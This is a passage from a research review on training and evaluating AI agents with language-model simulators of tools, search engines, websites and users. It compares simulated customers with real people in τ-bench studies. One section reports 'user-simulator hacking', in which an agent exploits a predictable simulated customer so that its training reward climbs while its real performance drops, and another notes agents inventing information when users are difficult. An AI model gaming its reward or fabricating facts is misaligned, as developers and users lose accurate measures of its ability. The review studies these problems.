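| Simulation without control instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulation with control instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

On MCPMark, the controlled simulation added about 16 solved tasks and the uncontrolled one about four. The improvement was concentrated in file management (16.7 to 30.0 per cent), the Postgres database (28.6 to 47.6) and the note-taking service Notion (25.0 to 42.9). Scores stayed at 17.4 per cent for GitHub and zero for the browser tool Playwright. The changes on Tool Decathlon were small. The scores are consistent with a test of 108 tasks, on which the gain would be four tasks and the drop without instructions would be one, which could be chance.

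The Qwen Team concludes that simulation in this setting works only with control, because the simulator otherwise has too little information to respond faithfully. That is plausible, but the instructions that provide this control don't only make the simulator more accurate by telling it what should happen. They also introduce difficulties that the agent has to overcome. An experiment with the same facts but no added difficulties would show which effect matters more. Developers need to know this because they can invent difficulties but need access to the real system to get the facts.

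The instructions include the required final state, so the simulator might also give away part of the solution. *Qwen-AgentWorld* notes in response that the agents were tested in real environments on tasks absent from training. Leaks therefore can't explain the higher scores, though they could still have made the training less effective.

### Invented facts and fictional worlds

A simulated search engine can teach an agent false facts, even when training adjusts the agent only on the words it wrote, as Sun and colleagues do, because the agent's reasoning and answers repeat claims from the search results. If a simulated page gives an invented sales figure for a real company and the grader accepts an answer based on it, training makes the agent more likely to state that figure, perhaps later without searching.

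The risk that an agent learns to repeat facts the simulator made up depends on how the agent is trained. When the reward depends on matching a known correct answer, an answer with a false figure normally gets no reward. The risk is higher when a language model grades the attempt from the simulated evidence alone, or when supervised fine-tuning uses recordings in which an agent repeats the made-up facts.

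The Qwen Team responds by making the whole world openly fictional. In one example from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the year is 2030 and 430 people have moved to Mars. The simulator then writes news articles and population records that fit this premise. Since these facts have no real counterpart, the agent should have nothing to confuse them with. The agent also can't skip the search and answer from memory.

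The team built 1,000 such worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows. Language models designed each database from real documents and filled it with invented records. Database queries produced the correct answers, and a model then wrote a question for each answer. Automatic checks confirmed that the records had realistic details, such as price ranges, and that an ordinary search could not find them.

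The simulated worlds still overlap with reality. One has a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029 that combines real brand names with invented phones. An agent trained in it might later treat one of these phones as a real product. The reported experiments measure how well agents search and don't test for this mistake. A simple test could ask a trained agent about the brands in its training worlds without giving it a search tool.

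Agents trained in these worlds got better at real searches, so the skill of searching seems to transfer even when every fact in training is false. They were tested on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent fills in a table with information from the web. It uses F1 scores, which penalize both missing and wrong entries. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved from 34.02 to 50.31 for individual cells and from 13.72 to 24.21 for whole rows. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B improved from 70.11 to 73.98 for cells and from 45.69 to 51.74 for rows.

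### Why the simulated search engine beat the live one

The Qwen Team also trained the smaller agent with a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent trained with simulated search reached 50.3 on WideSearch, compared with 45.6 for the one trained with live search. The agents' behaviour suggests a narrower explanation than the one in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which presents the result as simulation surpassing real training.

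A search engine returns a list of short extracts, and the agent can open a page to read more. The simulator had instructions to make its extracts "tease information without fully answering". Live extracts often contained enough to answer the question. Each agent adapted to its own search engine:

| Average calls per task | At the start | After simulated search | After live search |
|---|---|---|---|
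| Searches | about 5 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
| Pages opened | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Both agents learned to search less often, but the agent trained in simulation learned to open more pages, while the agent trained with live search learned to open fewer. WideSearch rewards complete tables, and reading whole pages helps to fill them in, so the test favoured the habit that the simulator was designed to teach. For questions that an extract can answer, opening more pages would probably take longer without improving the result.

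The training questions must also have differed, because a live search engine has no results for fictional facts. The 4.7-point lead therefore reflects the combined effect of the questions, the withheld answers and the simulated results. To isolate the effect of withholding answers, one could train an agent with the live search engine but cut its extracts short. If that agent also learned to open pages and matched the score of the agent trained on simulated results, the advantage would come from withholding answers, which any developer can do with real search results.

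The comparison still shows that a simulator can affect what an agent learns, since changing what the extracts contained was enough to reverse a habit within 60 steps. The Qwen Team made this change deliberately, and it suited the test. A simulator that accidentally left out information could shape an agent's behaviour just as strongly, and the developer might not notice until the agent used the real service.

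### Language-model simulators and program code

Tang and colleagues compared their fully simulated training with agents trained in executable environments from Wang and colleagues' Agent World Model and from EnvScaler. In both systems, a language model writes the environments as code. They also compared it with the simulated training of Li and colleagues. The simulator and the agent in the table were both Qwen3-8B, so the fully simulated method involved no stronger teacher.

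| Test | Untrained | Agent World Model (code) | EnvScaler (code) | Li and colleagues (simulated tools) | Tang and colleagues (all simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn tool calls, "Non-Live" | 87.77 | 87.52 | 87.42 | 32.40 | 89.65 |
| Single-turn tool calls, "Live" | 80.31 | 80.46 | 81.20 | 46.20 | 82.16 |
| Multi-turn tool calls | 39.88 | 39.75 | 44.50 | 2.00 | 46.38 |
| τ²-Bench airline | 24.00 | 30.00 | 24.00 | 38.00 | 26.00 |
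| τ²-Bench retail | 42.98 | 36.84 | 42.11 | 35.09 | 45.61 |
| τ²-Bench telecom | 15.79 | 12.28 | 8.77 | 3.51 | 17.54 |

The fully simulated training came first on five of the six tests and took 30 hours, compared with 170 for EnvScaler on the same machine. The most surprising finding here is that an 8-billion-parameter model can improve by practising in a world it simulates itself. Tang and colleagues attribute this to information that the simulator has and the agent lacks, such as the user's goal and the tools the task requires. Even a weak grader can recognise a good attempt more easily when its prompt includes the attempt's goal.

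With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the agent, EnvScaler did better on four of the six tests, including multi-turn tool calls, where it scored 38.75 against 35.62. Neither approach is consistently better. The methods also differ in much more than the source of the observations. Tang and colleagues, for example, adjust the difficulty of tasks during training. Fixing the difficulty at the highest level lowered the Qwen3-8B agent's multi-turn score from 46.38 to 41.50, and removing only the random variation in task settings lowered it to 44.50. Agents trained in an executable environment might gain as much from a similar schedule.

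In the two closest comparisons, agents trained for the same benchmark with and without a simulator. Training with a simulator worked better on OfficeBench and worse on ALFWorld. This fits the idea that a simulator helps most when the real environment gives poor feedback, but two cases are far too few to establish it.

Executable environments can also be poor for training. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) examined 500 websites that a language model had generated as training environments. The websites had an average of 12.4 defects each, such as broken links, contradictory information or missing buttons, and only 48.6 per cent of the tasks could be completed. If an order page has no button for exchanges, an agent that does everything right gets the same failing result as one that does nothing.

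The method repairs a website before training starts. Programs check the links and the database, and language models look for contradictions between pages and for missing steps in tasks. The system fixes the defects in order of importance, starting with those that others depend on. It stops when no critical defect remains and each task has at least one working sequence of actions. This raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8 per cent.

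During training, ordinary program code handles clicks, scrolling and typing. A generative model proposes a change to the database only at marked events, such as submitting an order. A program accepts the change only if it meets the event's preconditions and alters permitted fields. For the office chair, the precondition for an exchange could be that the order's status is "delivered". An exchange requested before delivery would then leave the database unchanged.

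Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained on the repaired sites learned better policies and transferred better to WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++. Their checks show that the tasks can be completed but don't measure how closely the sites resemble real websites.

### Randomised training data

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether variety helps, without using a simulator. They applied 22 kinds of disturbance, most taken from problems developers had reported on GitHub, to 199 simple tool-calling tasks. Typing errors and rephrased requests lowered accuracy by less than 5 per cent. Errors while a tool was running, such as timeouts, lowered it by roughly 30 per cent, and misleading descriptions of a tool's cost or speed lowered it by roughly 40 per cent.

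They then trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on 3,984 disturbed examples instead of 4,000 clean ones, leaving the training code unchanged. The examples covered 16 kinds of disturbance. On undisturbed tasks, the new agent's accuracy was 64.3 per cent, about the same as the 63.8 per cent of the agent trained on clean data. It also closed about 27 per cent of the gap caused by errors from running tools, although its training examples contained no such errors.

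Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent had become more persistent in retrying. This supports the idea behind domain randomisation. But their test inserts an error only after the first call and gives full credit if the agent then calls the correct tool, even when the error is that the service rejected the agent's credentials. Outside the test, repeating such a call would probably fail again, so some of the measured gain may come from a habit of retrying that is less useful there.

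### Repeated runs and the work of preparation

Most of the results above appear to come from one training run per condition. Reinforcement learning can produce different results when repeated, so small differences are weak evidence. The Claw-Eval and QwenClawBench scores average three test attempts, which reduces chance variation in testing but not in training. On τ²-Bench, the improvements Tang and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B amount to one more airline task out of 50 and two more telecom tasks out of 114.

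Test conditions can affect scores more than training does. Li and colleagues report that the untrained Qwen3-8B scores 16.0 on τ²-Bench airline and 31.6 on retail, while Tang and colleagues report 24.0 and 42.98. These differences of 8 and 11 points are larger than any τ²-Bench gain that Tang and colleagues found for that model. Scores from separate studies therefore can't show which simulator is better.

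The people who built each simulator also chose its tests and baselines. Tang and colleagues retrained agents with several competing methods, which is better than copying published scores, but they knew their own method best. Agents trained with Li and colleagues' method had very low tool-calling scores. Practice on shop and airline tasks may have damaged their other skills, or the settings may have been unsuitable. A group without a system of its own could distinguish these explanations by repeating each method several times with the same tasks, rewards and number of attempts.

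Simulation also replaces some of the work of building an environment with the work of describing one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* identifies the initial state as the bottleneck, because agents gain less when its description lacks detail. Language models can write much of this detail, as they did for the fictional worlds, but people still have to design the process, decide which facts a task depends on and check the results.

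For the MCP tasks, the details came from strong agents working in the real services. The method therefore uses access to a real system to turn a limited number of recordings into a larger, harder set of exercises. A company that can't run its order system for training would need another source for the hidden facts. Someone who knows the shop would have to write down every rule the agent might break, such as the rule that an undelivered chair can't be exchanged.

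## Simulated users compared with real people

Developers can check a simulated tool against the real tool's code, but they can check a simulated user only against what people say in the same situation. In 2026, two research groups had people take the simulated customer's place in τ-bench. Both found that the simulated customers were much more polite than the participants, and that agents generally did worse with people.

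### Building a user simulator

A user simulator needs a scenario hidden from the agent, instructions on what to reveal and when, and a stopping rule. In the office chair example, the scenario might contain the customer's email address, the order, the chair they want instead and what they will accept if the exchange is impossible. The instructions might be to mention one thing at a time and never make up an order number. The conversation ends when the simulator writes an agreed marker or reaches a maximum number of turns.

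At turn t, the simulator draws the customer's message u from

u(t) ~ p(· | z, u(1), a(1), …, u(t−1), a(t−1)),

where z is the hidden scenario and each a is a message from the agent. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, use a summary of the user's goal as z and stop after five user messages, enough for 91 per cent of the real conversations in their collection. Their basic simulator is an ordinary assistant model with a prompt that tells it to play a human user and avoid too much detail. One variant starts from a real person's opening message, and another adds a persona, such as an impatient user who expects short answers.

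The amount of detail in the scenario affects how the simulated user talks. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that a simulator with no goal is hard to direct towards a task, while one given a complete description mostly repeats it. They used a short statement of the goal without specifics. A τ-bench scenario has to be more specific because the agent needs the exact order and item, so the simulator has more text to copy.

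### Assistants and user language models

Most user simulators are assistant models prompted to act as users. Assistant training favours complete, well-organised answers without ambiguity or grammatical errors. But people writing to an assistant often leave things out, phrase requests confusingly and add details later, because typing takes effort.

Prompting seems to change this style very little. Naous and colleagues told GPT-4o to split information across turns, keep messages short and make occasional typos. On average, a detector of AI-written text still rated GPT-4o's opening messages only 3 per cent likely to be human, compared with 90 per cent for real users' messages.

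Assistant models also tend to remain helpful when they play users. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know the answer and asked the user. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39 per cent of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. In another test, the assistant suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o kept to its original goal 71 per cent of the time. A simulated customer with this habit might ask for an exchange but accept whatever else the shop's agent offers.

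Naous and colleagues trained user language models to write the user's side of a conversation. They used about 344,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection. GPT-4o summarised the user's goal in each one. The models learned to predict each user message from the goal and the conversation so far, and to write an end marker after the assistant's last reply. The researchers started from base models, which had been trained on general text but not as assistants, because starting from assistant models gave worse results.

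The table compares GPT-4o with the larger user model, UserLM-8b. The human figures come from PRISM, a separate collection of conversations.

| Measure | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words shared with the stated goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation when the person did (F1) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Detector's probability of human writing | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
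| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Keeping to the original goal | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

Naous and colleagues then had a GPT-4o assistant solve 65 maths and programming tasks with different simulated users. It scored 74.6 per cent with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4 per cent with UserLM-8b. They interpret the lower score as the more realistic estimate, but no people attempted these tasks. UserLM-8b gave less of the required information and often added requirements that were not in the task, such as forbidding certain built-in functions. Some of the drop may therefore come from harder or incomplete tasks rather than a more human way of talking.

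### The User-Sim Index

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The participants, adults in the United States, read a task's instructions and played the customer in a chat with an agent running on GPT-5.2. They ended the conversation themselves, then rated the agent. Three separate groups each covered every task once, giving 495 conversations. A GPT-5 judge screened the conversations, and only those with adequate role-playing and survey answers stayed in the data.

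The User-Sim Index summarises how closely a simulator resembles these participants on a scale from 0 to 100. It averages six components. Four of them describe behaviour:

- **Communication style (D1)** covers features such as message length, politeness and very short replies.
- **Information pattern (D2)** covers how much the user reveals and how early.
- **Clarification (D3)** covers questions, pushback and expressions of certainty or doubt.
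- **Error reaction (D4)** covers emotion, accusations and changes of plan.

Each component averages several measures. For a measure with value M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

100 · 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 29.0 per cent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's score on this measure is therefore 100 · 2 · 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7. Politeness appeared in 15.3 per cent of people's messages and 49.0 per cent of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 48.

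The fifth component uses the expected calibration error (ECE), which compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues sort the tasks into five difficulty levels and calculate

ECE = Σ_b w_b · |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|,

where w_b is the share of tasks at level b and the two p values are success rates. The sixth component, Eval, is 100 · (1 − MAE), where MAE is the average difference between the simulator's and the participants' ratings of the agent, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The index is then

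USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6.

The human row below compares the groups of participants with one another.

| User | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Eval | ECE | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
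| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all the simulators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest indexes but matched human success rates as closely as the groups of participants matched one another. The calibration error is therefore more useful than the overall index to a developer who only wants to estimate an agent's success rate.

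More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.7, while the small GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the test on five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, their ranking stayed mostly the same.

UserLM-8b's low score shows that training on real messages doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour in a different kind of conversation. It was trained on chats with ChatGPT and short goals, whereas τ-bench gives it a detailed role. It used almost twice as many order numbers and other identifiers per message as people did (4.8 against 2.6), and it began some conversations by claiming to be a customer service agent.

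### Which behaviours made the tasks easier

The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8 per cent of conversations, and less often with the four models trained to simulate users or human-like behaviour. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to those models' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions, not to greater realism.

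Simulated users may make tasks easier by volunteering information, cooperating when the agent makes mistakes and never showing real frustration. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent's first lookup failed, and the conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the customer, it gave the same details in full sentences, the agent found the order immediately, and the conversation took three turns.

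In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The human participant replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking, even though the agent had just said it was for a different route. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its plan or suggested an alternative in 19.1 per cent of messages, compared with 8.4 per cent for people.

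These differences are real, but the study didn't change one behaviour at a time, so it can't show how much each one raised the agent's success rate. Most simulators differ from people more in style than in anything else, but politeness probably helps an agent less than getting information early does. The measures of how users react to errors also count words such as "instead" in every message, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

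In a small experiment, these behaviours proved hard to correct with a prompt. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for real people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for real people, and emotional language became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

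Simulated users also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 rated it 1.11 points higher than people did for seeming human, on a three-option scale, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

People also disagreed with τ-bench's reward. They considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that received a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those that received 1. The benchmark may reject some acceptable solutions, but customers can't see the database, so a participant might be satisfied with a product exchange even if the agent recorded the wrong chair.

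### Participants in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model simulating the user. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the user, 67.8 with GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That 9-point range could make one agent look better than another merely because they were tested with different simulated users.

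People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in 18 of the tasks. The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. Those in the other three countries were aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 people, each of whom completed four tasks. The instructions omitted names and personality cues so that participants would write as they normally do.

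The table shows the agent's success rate and the calibration error, here in percentage points. With the simulated user, the success rate on these tasks was 50.0 per cent.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
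| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap in success between the two US dialect groups was statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, where the success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, although the second rate comes from only 22 participants. Differences in success between countries were not significant.

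The calibration errors are less certain. A group of 40 people produced about 27 conversations at each of the six difficulty levels. With samples this small, even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly 5 points by chance. The smaller groups, such as India and Nigeria, are therefore hard to rank, but the 8.6-point gap between the two larger dialect groups is harder to explain by chance.

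Seshadri and colleagues also tried two changes to the simulator's prompt. Limiting polite phrases reduced the error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points and for Indian participants by 6.2, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a typical local name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India and raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. A developer who chose a prompt to match one group could therefore make the simulator less accurate for another.

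### Whether the two studies conflict

The findings seem to conflict on when simulation makes an agent look better. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe simulated users as an "easy mode". Seshadri and colleagues report that simulation overestimates agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimates it on the hardest ones. The studies also differ in almost every part of their design.

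| | Zhou, Sun and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 165, retail and airline | 18, retail only |
| Participants | 451 in the US | About 40 in most groups, four countries |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Simulators compared with people | 31 | GPT-4o only |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US) |
| Success with simulators | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |
| Basis for task difficulty | Average over all simulators | Five runs with GPT-4o |

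On average, both studies found that agents succeed more often with simulated users than with real people. In the second study, the agent's success rate was 50.0 per cent with the simulator, 45.2 per cent with US participants and between 43 and 47 per cent with participants elsewhere. The US gap comes entirely from speakers of African American Vernacular English, since the rate for speakers of Standard American English was 50.6 per cent. The first study found a larger gap, but for its most lenient simulators, and Seshadri and colleagues found that the choice of simulator can change the result by 9 points.

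The finding that simulated users underestimate the agent's success on the hardest tasks is weaker than it looks. Seshadri and colleagues picked three tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, so the simulated success rate was zero by definition and any success with a person counts as underestimation. A task can end up in this group by chance, since an agent with a true success rate of 30 per cent on a task has about a 17 per cent chance of failing it five times in a row. US participants succeeded in 30.8 per cent of attempts at these tasks. New simulated runs on the same three tasks would show how much of that difference is real.

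The overestimate on moderately difficult tasks is more convincing. The agent succeeded in 60 per cent of simulated runs of these tasks but only 39.0 per cent of conversations with US participants. Luck in choosing the tasks should, if anything, have made the simulation underestimate success, because the average over all retail tasks was about 68 per cent. But this level also contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of the gap.

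The first study averaged difficulty over 31 simulators, so its result depends much less on luck. But its calibration error uses absolute differences, which don't show whether simulators overrated or underrated the agent at each level. Separate success rates for each level would most directly test whether the studies disagree.

The studies also differ on how much simulated users write. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found them too wordy, but Seshadri and colleagues found that their messages were about as long as real people's, averaging 13.4 words compared with 11 to 15 across the human groups. Both studies found simulated users too polite. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, 39.2 per cent of simulated messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 19.9 per cent of human ones.

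Both studies are limited because their human participants were role-playing. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone in 62.2 per cent of those with people and 40.0 per cent of those with simulators. Some participants misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. Real customers can be unclear too, but they don't have to learn what they want from a written scenario. Agents might therefore do somewhat better with real customers than with these participants.

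### When a correct reply is still unrealistic

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that simulated users can be reliable. The benchmark has 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as shopping and email, and the agent has to ask the user for missing information, a decision or approval. The simulated user has a short list of questions and answers instead of a free-form role. The model playing the user matches each message from the agent to a listed question and gives the corresponding answer. If nothing matches, it tells the agent to decide for itself.

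Chen, Trivedi and colleagues reviewed 312 replies from simulated users, asking whether a person with the same knowledge would respond similarly, and judged only 4 (1.3 per cent) wrong. The agent's score depended little on which model played the user. An agent running on GPT-5.5 scored 39.2 per cent with GPT-4.1 as the user, 44.5 with GPT-5 and 41.8 with GPT-5.5. All three models come from OpenAI, so models from other developers might differ more.

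The low error rate shows that a narrow task and a fixed list of facts keep a simulated user consistent. It isn't evidence that the simulated user behaves like a person, because no real users took part and the reviewers judged each reply separately. The participant's "Daiki Johnson 80273" and GPT-4o's full sentence both correctly answer the same question. If every simulated customer wrote the full sentence, reviewers could approve every reply, but the agent would never encounter the short version.

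This design also leaves out things that real people do, such as answering half a question, objecting without being asked or changing their minds. The list can include a planned mistake. For example, a customer might ask to return 32 orders, then correct the number to 4 when told there aren't that many. But the agent encounters the mistake only if it asks the right question.

*AppWorld-UL* also gives the clearest evidence that early information makes tasks easier. The GPT-5.5 agent's success rate rose from 41.8 to 78.1 per cent when it received all the user's answers at the start. The lower score also required the agent to have asked every necessary question, so the two aren't exactly comparable, but the size of the change supports the view that customers who volunteer everything inflate an agent's score.

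### Ranking agents and testing them with difficult users

A simulator might overestimate every agent's success rate and still rank the agents correctly. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared simulators with people, using 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. The best simulators used profiles of a user's background and writing style. Their ratings of the assistants had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgments on both tasks (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

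Under common statistical assumptions, a correlation of 0.7 means that the simulator and people put about three in four pairs in the same order. That may be enough to tell a strong assistant from a weak one, but not to choose between two close competitors. Zhou, Sun and colleagues sensibly recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking.

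Differences in method may explain why profiles succeeded in *SimulatorArena* while the persona prompt for GPT-5-mini failed. The persona prompt gave general advice about human behaviour, whereas *SimulatorArena* used profiles of users and tested different tasks. Agreement on which assistant is better is also easier to achieve than matching people's politeness, hesitation and success rates.

Another approach is to make simulated users difficult on purpose. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) adds four behaviours: requesting unavailable services, drifting off topic, showing impatience and sending incomplete messages. The simulator still provides everything the agent needs to complete the task. Strong agents did significantly worse with these users on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about services such as hotel bookings. The agents invented more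 information, and some conversations broke down.

This test separates the effect of a customer's difficult manner from the effect of missing facts better than UserLM-8b's conversations do, because the agent still receives the information it needs. It can show that an agent fails when a customer becomes impatient, but to estimate how often this will happen in a shop, we also need to know how many customers are impatient.

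## Training experiments with simulated users

An agent trained with a simulated customer can adapt to the way one model plays that role. Its reward then keeps rising while it gets worse at serving other customers.

### Overfitting to one simulated customer

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, observed this in environments where everything except the customer ran as program code. A language model wrote a company's rules and turned them into database triggers, small programs that can refuse a change to a record. Such a trigger could block the early exchange of the office chair, whatever the agent and the customer had agreed. The reward also came from the database. If D₀ is the number of differences from the correct final state at the start, and D(t) is the number after turn t, the agent's progress is

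P(t) = 1 − min(D(t), D₀) / D₀.

At each turn, the agent's reward was the change in P, minus a fixed penalty for any action the database rejected. The agent couldn't gain reward by convincing a lenient grader, so the simulated customer was the main thing left to exploit.

Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. In one run they sampled the customer's messages at a temperature of 0.1, which makes them predictable, and in the other at 1.0. They then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, first with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and then with GPT-4.1.

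The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more training reward, and earned it sooner. Its test scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high, but with GPT-4.1 its retail score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned less training reward, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's. Randomness had a similar effect in the simulated Doom game.

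Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking, and suggest that the agent learned phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The curves would look much the same if the agent had only become used to the simulator's writing style, without gaining any improper help. Comparing conversations from before and after the peak could distinguish the two explanations. In both cases, the decline won't show up in tests that use only the training simulator. A developer who also tests with a second model can stop training before the decline starts.

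*LOGIGEN*'s main result is a rise from 40.7 to 79.5 per cent on τ²-Bench. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. The gain is probably not an artefact of using the same simulated customer for both, because the temperature was 1.0, the setting at which results held up with GPT-4.1 as the customer. But the comparison with GPT-5's 80.0 per cent is uneven, because GPT-5 was tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

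### Assistants that people compared

A second simulator is still not a person, so Suh and colleagues trained several assistants with different simulated users and had people compare them. The assistants all started as the same 3-billion-parameter model, and only the simulated user differed in training. They held ordinary conversations and used no tools.

The four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were prompted to role-play a user. One of these was a basic version, another opened with a real person's message, and the third used randomly chosen personas. The fourth simulator was trained on users' messages from WildChat, much like UserLM-8b. Two judge models that could see the user's goal scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward.

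In the human test, 283 participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants, whose replies appeared side by side. Participants chose the better reply for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from that reply. Each pair of assistants was compared at least 450 times.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% confidence interval |
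|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-playing user produced no improvement that people could detect, though the interval does not rule out a small one. People had a modest but clear preference for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. They often described it as more personal and attentive to context, and sometimes as too long-winded for short pieces. They found the assistant trained with the role-playing user thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

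The participants didn't try the assistants trained with the two improved role-playing simulators, so the evidence for those assistants comes from tests scored by models. One test used WildBench, which contains 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist of about 11 requirements for the assistant's next reply. Suh and colleagues had three new judge models check the replies against these lists. They also paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with, including one fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations. The two judges used in training scored these conversations, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

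| Simulated user in training | WildBench requirements met | Wins against untrained on WildBench | Score with the basic role-playing user | Score with the later fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-play, real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
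| Fine-tuned on people's messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

The four trained assistants score almost the same when tested with the basic role-playing user, but differ by up to 9.8 points with the later fine-tuned user. Suh and colleagues point out that earlier studies usually tested an assistant with the simulator that had trained it, which would hide this difference. They suggest testing with several simulators as a cheaper substitute for a human study.

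That substitute seems better at ranking assistants than at measuring improvement. The assistant trained with basic role-play gained 12 points when tested with the later fine-tuned simulator, but people saw no difference between it and the untrained assistant. The same judges had supplied the training reward, so part of the gain may reflect what they score highly. WildBench uses different judges, but its tasks come from the same collection of users that the fine-tuned simulator imitates, which may favour that simulator.

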